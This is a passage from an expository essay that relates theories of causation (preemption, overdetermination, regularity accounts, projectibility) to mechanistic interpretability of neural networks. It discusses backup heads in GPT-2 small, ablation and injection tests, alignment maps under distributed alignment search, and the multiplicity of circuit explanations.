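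Instead of only removing the core's signal, they varied it on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between them. The contribution of a later component r to the verdict was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part of r's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ_r measures how r responds to the core. If γ_r is negative, r opposes the verdict more strongly as the core's support for it increases. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

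Suppose the core contributes 3λ to the verdict and a counterweight contributes −2λ. Normally λ = 1, so the total is 3 − 2 = 1. Setting λ to 0 removes both contributions, so the total falls by 1 instead of by the 3 that the core contributed. No backup has switched on, even though the smaller drop makes it look as if something has repaired two-thirds of the damage.

Of the 81 later components that the core could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses, and the lines predicted responses at settings not used in the fitting with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. The response of a backup that switched on only when the signal was nearly gone would have stayed flat at first and then risen. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same linear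 law, and all seven were counterweights.

The scale also shows why ablations are hard to compare. If a core neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement corresponds to λ = −4, which is well below its usual activation on a false statement.

Given these results, preemption describes the counterweights poorly, since they are active in the intact model. They resemble the cancelling routes behind Woodward's contributing causes. The results do not show that every backup is a counterweight, because the main experiments used only one task and one position in the text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that, as the first ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero.

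The backup name movers also differ in whether their effects depend on the name movers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested the four that behave most like name movers. Three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they are additional contributors rather than preempted backups. Among the other backups, one head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, and another head went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

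### Removing and injecting activations

Mueller's main practical point is that testing components one at a time systematically misses redundant causes. Removing every combination of components in turn would find them, but there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Preemption is somewhat easier to discover than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found one cause can remove it and look for others that then become important.

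Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a method. They measure the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers present and then with them absent, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that a perfectly inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if one tests components only in the intact model. But researchers must know which primary components to remove before they can use the method.

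Mueller also recommends both removing and injecting activations. A component would then count as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces it. In the example network on (1,0,0.9,0), this test identifies both g3 and g4 as causes. With both at 0, the answer is "different relation", and restoring either one changes it back.

In real models, removing a head's information can have a much smaller effect than injecting it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 1,000 pairs of prompts, each consisting of an ordinary sentence and one with three unrelated names. Putting one name-mover head's activation from the unrelated-name run into the ordinary run lowered the margin by 0.294. Putting its activation from the ordinary run into the unrelated-name run raised the margin by 2.575. The head ranked twelfth in the test that removes information and first in the test that injects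 it.

But injecting activations tends to miss causes that depend on other components being active, while removing activations tends to miss causes that have substitutes. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the information from the duplicate-token heads and two related classes, these nine heads ranked between 2nd and 26th. When they injected it instead, the heads ranked between 19th and 139th, because these heads can do little unless other heads are active too.

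An injection also shows only what a component can do. If Billy's stone hit an intact bottle, the bottle would shatter, but this does not make Billy's throw a cause when Suzy's stone has already broken it. To find out which component produced the output on a particular run, one still has to check what the other components were doing.

Mueller argues that missing a few redundant parts can matter even in a large model, because some kinds of information may have more copies than others, so the missing parts would not be a random sample. More varied inputs can also help distinguish redundant parts from parts with different functions. For instance, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms might both help to predict the name of a country. They could look redundant on a narrow set of questions but show different functions on a wider one.

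### Necessity and sufficiency of a circuit

Researchers use similar tests for whole circuits. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, which tests sufficiency. It is complete if it includes all the parts that contribute to the behaviour. One test of completeness is to remove the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, which shows whether the circuit is necessary.

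Redundancy separates these standards. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe connections in a model as logic gates:

- AND gate: a component needs all of several inputs.
- OR gate: any one of the inputs is enough.
- ADDER gate: each input contributes separately to the total.

A faithful circuit needs only one input of each OR gate, because the others are superfluous as long as that one works, but a complete circuit needs all of them. Most methods favor small circuits, so they tend to keep one arbitrary input, which is one reason different searches can yield different circuits.

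Chen and colleagues combined removal with injection to find all three kinds of gate in GPT-2 small. Adding injection made the circuits more complete but not noticeably more faithful. On the indirect object task, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

The tests remain complicated even with the new methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The effect of the other heads depended on whether the circuit was intact. They helped when it was, and ablating them lowered the margin by 1.44. When the circuit was ablated, they pushed the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the margin by 1.08.

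Circuits with different parts can also have similar scores. Gong and colleagues measured a circuit's incompleteness as the difference between its response to losing the name movers and the full model's response. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced this difference from 0.47 to 0.24. A cruder method, which selected heads with large effects after the name movers were removed, reduced it further, to 0.18, but ablating those heads disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as ablating the heads from the first method. Gong and colleagues also tested their method on eight other models, and the heads it selected always improved a circuit more than random heads did.

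### Overdetermination in language models

In 2024, Mueller wrote that no one had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The backup name movers and the Hydra effect were already known examples of preemption. But when several components have the same effect at the same time, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one makes a measurable difference.

The OR gates in GPT-2 small are the closest match. Removing one input of an OR gate changed the model's output very little, as one would expect if the other inputs were enough. The inputs are also more like the two simultaneous stones than like a backup, because Chen and colleagues identified them by the effect of injecting their normal activations, and injecting the normal activation of an inactive backup would do nothing.

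This is good evidence that overdetermination occurs, at least approximately, in a small language model. "Very little" is not zero, and sorting connections into gates requires a cut-off for what counts as an effect. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than OR gates, which supports Mueller's expectation that causes in networks usually add up. For larger models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, wrote in 2026 only that overdetermination and preemption seem likely to be frequent.

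### What regularity theorists gain

Mueller concludes that these problems are not a reason to abandon counterfactual theories. In Mueller's view, returning to regularity theories would amount to equating causation with correlation, and would count too many things as causes. Mueller treats Mackie's theory and its successors separately. They have made progress with overdetermination and non-transitivity, but Mueller doubts that one could find satisfying evidence to distinguish the causes they identify from strong correlations.

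It is fair to criticize the constant conjunction account for equating causation with correlation, but less fair to criticize Graßhoff and May or Baumgartner for this. Their theories exclude false causes, such as the Manchester hooters and g3, once the record contains runs that separate them from the real causes.

Mueller's doubt about evidence is more convincing, because regularity theorists need those runs. In the table for (1,0,0.9,0), the answer is "same relation" in the first three rows. From these runs alone, we could not tell that the answer required either g3 or g4, and minimisation would remove both. Only the run with both units at 0 shows that at least one of them must be active. Interventionists need the same run to show that changing both units changes the answer.

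Regularity accounts therefore define overdetermination more simply, since "g3 or g4 is active" already means that either unit is enough. For preemption, they need active routes and a sufficiently detailed set of factors, which is no simpler than Halpern's rule about what to hold fixed. Neither approach makes redundant causes easier to find in a network.

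## When many algorithms fit the same network

The example network matches the algorithm with B1 and B2 under every interchange intervention, but other algorithms might match it equally well. If every network matched every algorithm under some alignment map, we could learn nothing about how a network works from a perfect match. This possibility is the hardest problem for interventionist explanations that use task-level concepts. Philosophers raised it about computation in general long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

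### Putnam's rock

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that if implementing a computation only requires passing through states that correspond to its steps, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, while a rock passes through the physical states s1, s2, s3 and s4 as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, as the machine does. John Searle published a similar argument in 1992.

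Chalmers requires the system's parts to have the same causal structure as the computation's parts. This seems to exclude the rock, which has no obvious parts related to one another as B1 and B2 are to C. The correspondence must also hold for states the system never entered, so any state of the rock that counts as A would have to lead to one that counts as B.

An interventionist can accept both requirements, since they concern what would happen if something were changed. But the requirements may be too weak if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex.

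Geiger and colleagues illustrate the worry with another system that solves Premack's task. It computes D1, which is 1 if x1 = x2 and 0 otherwise. It also computes D2 in a single step from all four inputs. D2 is 1 if the two pairs stand in the same relation, and the output C copies it. Neither D2 nor C depends on D1, so changing D1 alone never changes C.

One can still translate this system into the algorithm with B1 and B2 by letting B1 = D1 and letting B2 be 1 if D1 = D2 and 0 otherwise. On the input (1,1,0,0), both D1 and D2 are 1, so both B1 and B2 are 1. Setting B1 to 0 while B2 stays at 1 means setting both D1 and D2 to 0. C then becomes 0, as it does in the algorithm. Every such intervention matches the algorithm, but only because the intervention "on B1" also overwrites D2, which already holds the answer.

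### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a translation almost always exists. Their alignment maps give each layer of a network new coordinates and assign some of these to the algorithm's variables. The change of coordinates must be one-to-one but can otherwise take any form. The rotations that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns are a simple special case.

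The theorem has five assumptions:

- Countable inputs: one could number all the possible inputs, as one can for texts and digital images.
- No lost information: different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- Reachable answers: in every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
- Enough room: the network can give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, and have at least one left over in each layer.
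- Success: the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network on every interchange intervention.

The proof starts by choosing coordinates so that each one alone identifies the state of the whole layer. In a layer with two coordinates, the state that input 2 produces might become (2,2), and the state that input 5 produces might become (5,5). If the first coordinate stands for B1, its value identifies the layer's state. Because that state preserves all the information about the input, the map can assign the coordinate's value to the value B1 should have.

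Suppose someone copies the first coordinate from input 5 into a run on input 2. No input produces the result, (5,2), so the map can translate it into any activations not already used. The algorithm gives a definite answer for (5,2), and the map translates (5,2) into activations that lead the network to that answer. There are always enough such activations, because each answer has uncountably many, while interchanges can create only countably many new combinations. The map therefore fixes the result of every intervention in advance, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

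The theorem does not apply to the example network because the network loses information. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both set all four first-layer units to 0. An algorithm could detect a mismatch in the first pair by checking whether at least one of its numbers is 1 and whether both are. No map can find these two variables in the hidden units, since the units take the same values for (0,0) and (1,1). But Sutter and colleagues argue that larger networks rarely lose information in this way. They proved that transformers, the type of network behind language models, almost surely do not do so before training, and they found no such losses in the small networks they tested.

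The proof also relies on numbers of unlimited precision, which computers do not have, and it does not show that anyone could find the required map. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the problem arises in practice.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment on Premack's task with three kinds of map: individual units, linear maps such as rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can represent complex non-linear maps. With linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the algorithm with both relations fell sharply by the third layer, as in the original experiment, but it was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The earlier evidence about where the network stores the two relations therefore depended on the choice of map. With the most complex maps, IIA exceeded 80 per cent even in networks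 that had never been trained.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the task was again to identify the indirect object. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent for randomly initialised models of every size. They could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest fully trained models, which still could not do the task.

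The results from networks that fail the task are evidence separate from the theorem, because these networks violate its last assumption. A model with random weights cannot identify which name is the indirect object, so the problem must be that the map did this itself.

As training progressed, simpler maps could match the model. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to extract, although a perfect match alone is not evidence that it does.

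The IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. On Premack's task, no map found the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, although the network seemed to contain this information. The non-linear map was probably too small to extract it.

### Counting the explanations of one network

Complex maps are not the only source of competing explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for an exhaustive search. They searched in four ways:

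- Circuits: they tried the possible subsets of units and connections and kept those that gave the right answer by themselves.
- Interpretations: for each of these circuits, they looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the units' activations.
- Algorithms: they listed different logical formulas for XOR. One is "p or q, but not both", and another is "p without q, or q without p". There are 56 with up to three levels of gates.
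- Locations: given an algorithm, they looked for groups of units that matched its internal variables with an IIA of 100 per cent.

They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They also tested two algorithms in this network and found 159 locations where one of them fit perfectly, including some for each. None of this required rotations or other complex maps, because every variable corresponded to particular units.

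When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The numbers fell when they trained a network to compute up to four logic gates at once, so a network that uses its units for many purposes may allow fewer explanations. A larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

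These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra unit, and a network with redundant parts can contain several sufficient circuits at once. The disagreement is more serious when two algorithms assign different meanings to the same units. If one interprets a unit as "p or q" and another interprets it as "p and q", they cannot both describe what the unit computes. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can settle such cases, since one explanation may need only one more unit than a completely different one.

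### Pathways that are normally inactive

Even a linear map can create a misleading match. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that copying activations along one direction can change a model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They combine two directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Activations along the disconnected direction differ between two prompts but do not affect the output, while activations along the dormant direction are the same for both prompts but would affect the output if they changed.

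Suppose a layer's state is (c, d), where c is disconnected and d is dormant, and the output depends only on d. Prompt A produces (1,0) and prompt B produces (−1,0). Copying the whole state from A to B changes c but not d, so the output stays the same. Copying only the component along v, which points in the direction (1,1), adds (1,1) to B's state and gives (0,1). The output changes because d is now 1, although it was 0 on both prompts.

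Using DAS, Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. It seemed to carry the position of a name, but the layer it was in contributed almost nothing to the indirect object circuit. They found similar cases in the recall of facts. DAS also found a direction elsewhere in the model that further experiments confirmed, so they do not reject the method altogether. But they expect misleading directions in most layers of a certain type that lie between two components of a circuit, and consider it implausible that the model uses all of them.

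Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including some of the developers of DAS, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, they argued that an explanation DAS produces is still useful because one can use it to predict and control the model. According to Sutter and colleagues, they also argued that the supposed illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and depend on how one defines causation.

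In the small example, the two sides are partly answering different questions. The combined direction counts as a cause of the output on Woodward's minimal definition, since changing it changes the output. Someone who wants to control the output could therefore use it. But it does not explain why the two prompts led to the outputs they did, because d never varied on those runs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of copying a direction with that of copying the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining part has an opposing effect on the output. In the small example, copying along v raises d by 1, copying along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1, and copying the whole state leaves it unchanged.

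Tanyel and Ayvaz found such excesses in most cases they tested. For example, in one small language model that completed movie reviews, intervening on a direction that DAS had learned at a point just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. The usual way of training DAS rewards ever larger effects. When they trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. So a larger effect is not a sign that the method has isolated a concept more precisely. However, the comparison cannot prove that the network doesn't use a direction, because the network could regularly use two pathways that cancel each other.

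### Restricting the alignment maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This restriction is principled because a layer usually begins by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum extracts.

In the example network, the restriction gives B1 a definite location. Without it, one can also find B1 in the second layer, by translating g1 to g4 back into a and b, replacing a, and translating the result forwards again. No linear map can do this. If both pairs match in one input and neither matches in another, copying B1 from either input to the other should leave exactly one pair mismatched, so the output's sum should end above 0 both times. The sum starts at 0 in one case and at −1.98 in the other, so it would have to rise both times, but under a linear map the two changes are equal and opposite.

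A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss any variable that a network stored non-linearly. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a pretrained language model, although some features of language models take several dimensions to represent.

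Linear maps also leave much of the problem unsolved. The misleading directions of Makelov and colleagues are linear, and the competing explanations of the XOR network did not require complex maps. Sutter and colleagues add that linear maps sometimes reach an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps too can learn part of the task. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to believe the network stores the information linearly. Otherwise researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they already had to do with probes, and no one has found a principled way to do this.

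This choice remains necessary even with better metrics. Méloux and colleagues, who tested metrics on ten systems with known explanations, concede that a sufficiently complex map could still pass their best metric. Intervening on unmapped variables makes this harder but does not rule it out.

### Requiring that the states represent the concept

Another reply is that a network implements an algorithm only if its internal states represent what the algorithm's variables stand for. A system that solves Premack's task with B1 would then need a state that means "the objects in the first pair are the same". D1 carries this information but plays no part in producing the answer, so it fails the requirement that the system use the information.

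But many philosophers hold that a state gets its meaning at least partly from its causal role, and we can't identify that role until we know which algorithm the system implements. If the system implements every algorithm under some map, this account of meaning gives it a corresponding representation for each one. In the system with D1 and D2, one could treat the whole operation of changing both variables as representing B1. Geiger and colleagues think the operation would then both carry the information and contribute to the answer.

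A related problem arises when a network seems to misrepresent an input. Suppose it follows the algorithm with B1 and B2 except on one mismatched pair, which it treats as alike. This is a mistake according to that algorithm, but not according to another that makes an exception for exactly this pair and so matches the network perfectly. To call the result an error, one has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it matches less well.

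This reply therefore requires either an account of meaning that does not depend entirely on causal role or a theory of which states are natural. Geiger and colleagues point out that either would go beyond a purely interventionist account, which relies only on manipulation and what-if questions.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept that a network can easily count as implementing an algorithm. By interventionist standards, even a contrived map is faultless, since it specifies how to change the network to get any result the algorithm predicts. On their view, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues could even provide a method for controlling networks. But a contrived map lacks explanatory value, because people rarely want to explain only the behaviour they have already observed. They usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further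 training.

Suppose a child solves Premack's task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the algorithm with B1 and B2 and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, they should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If they fail, the original explanation was at best true of a limited set of objects. Similarly, the map that worked for one set of names but not for others was at best true of a limited set of names.

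Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether known algorithms help to predict when a language model will answer correctly. They mainly used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and five tasks. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm for the task and use DAS to find its variables in the model.
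2. Take a new input and record the value of one of these variables.
3. Copy this value into runs on several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Predict that the model will answer the new input correctly if these runs end as the algorithm says they should.

For the indirect object task, the variable records whether the correct name comes first or second. If its value in the new sentence is "first", copying that value into a sentence that mentions Mary and then John should make the model answer "Mary".

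The table compares this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to predict correctness from the last word or word fragment of the prompt. A score of 1 means a method ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Familiar inputs | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
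| The same, with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, familiar names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| The same, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| The same, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe was best on familiar prices but not much better than guessing once the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation lost much less accuracy and was the best method in eight of the ten tests with altered inputs. Its advantage was small on the exam questions, which cover so many subjects that researchers know only a very incomplete algorithm for answering them.

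This is good evidence that variables found by intervention can support predictions beyond the inputs used to find them. It does not show that prediction can select one algorithm from many, because Huang and colleagues used one algorithm for each task, taken from earlier research, and did not compare it with alternatives. They also used only linear maps, so the study does not test the contrived maps. Their method predicts whether the model will be right, but not what it will output when it is wrong.

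Huang and colleagues also found that IIA is an imperfect guide to predictive value. Across locations in the model, higher IIA generally went with better predictions, but not once IIA was close to 1. Some early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, perhaps because the model computes the variable there whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest choosing the location that predicts better when two have similar IIA.

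### Projectible regularities again

Requiring an alignment map to predict results on new inputs resembles requiring laws to be projectible, a test that "jade is green" failed in Kim's example. Nelson Goodman made the general point in 1955 with an invented word, "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but only "green" supports the right prediction about emeralds examined later. Like "grue", an alignment map that works only for the names used to train it fits all the observed cases but fails on new ones.

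Regularity theorists already had to exclude such contrived categories, and interventionists turn out to have the same problem. They can reject the law about g3 and g4 by setting g3 by hand, because setting g3 is a definite operation, whatever algorithm one has in mind. But what it means to set B1 depends on the alignment map, and if the map is unrestricted, every intervention can have the expected result. Interventions can therefore test a claim about given variables, but cannot by themselves show that the variables are suitable. For that, interventionists also need some form of projectibility.

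Interventionist and regularity accounts can respond in the same way. Geiger and colleagues accept that some true claims about implementation explain little, much as Cohen and Callender accept that some laws interest no one.

Interventionists can still do without exceptionless laws, because their generalisations about the results of interventions only have to extend to the new inputs one cares about. Projectibility is still not part of what causation is, since a contrived variable can make a difference to the output. The comparison with the probe shows that interventions also helped Huang and colleagues find the projectible variables. A regularity theorist could welcome this result and treat interventions as a good way to discover which regularities will continue to hold.

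Predictions on new inputs cannot always distinguish between explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted agree on them. The explanations might still disagree about the effects of damage or further training, which would give a reason to choose between them. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more one could demand if the only aim were to explain a fixed set of responses by one network at one time. Two algorithms might then be like Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues cite as theories that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.
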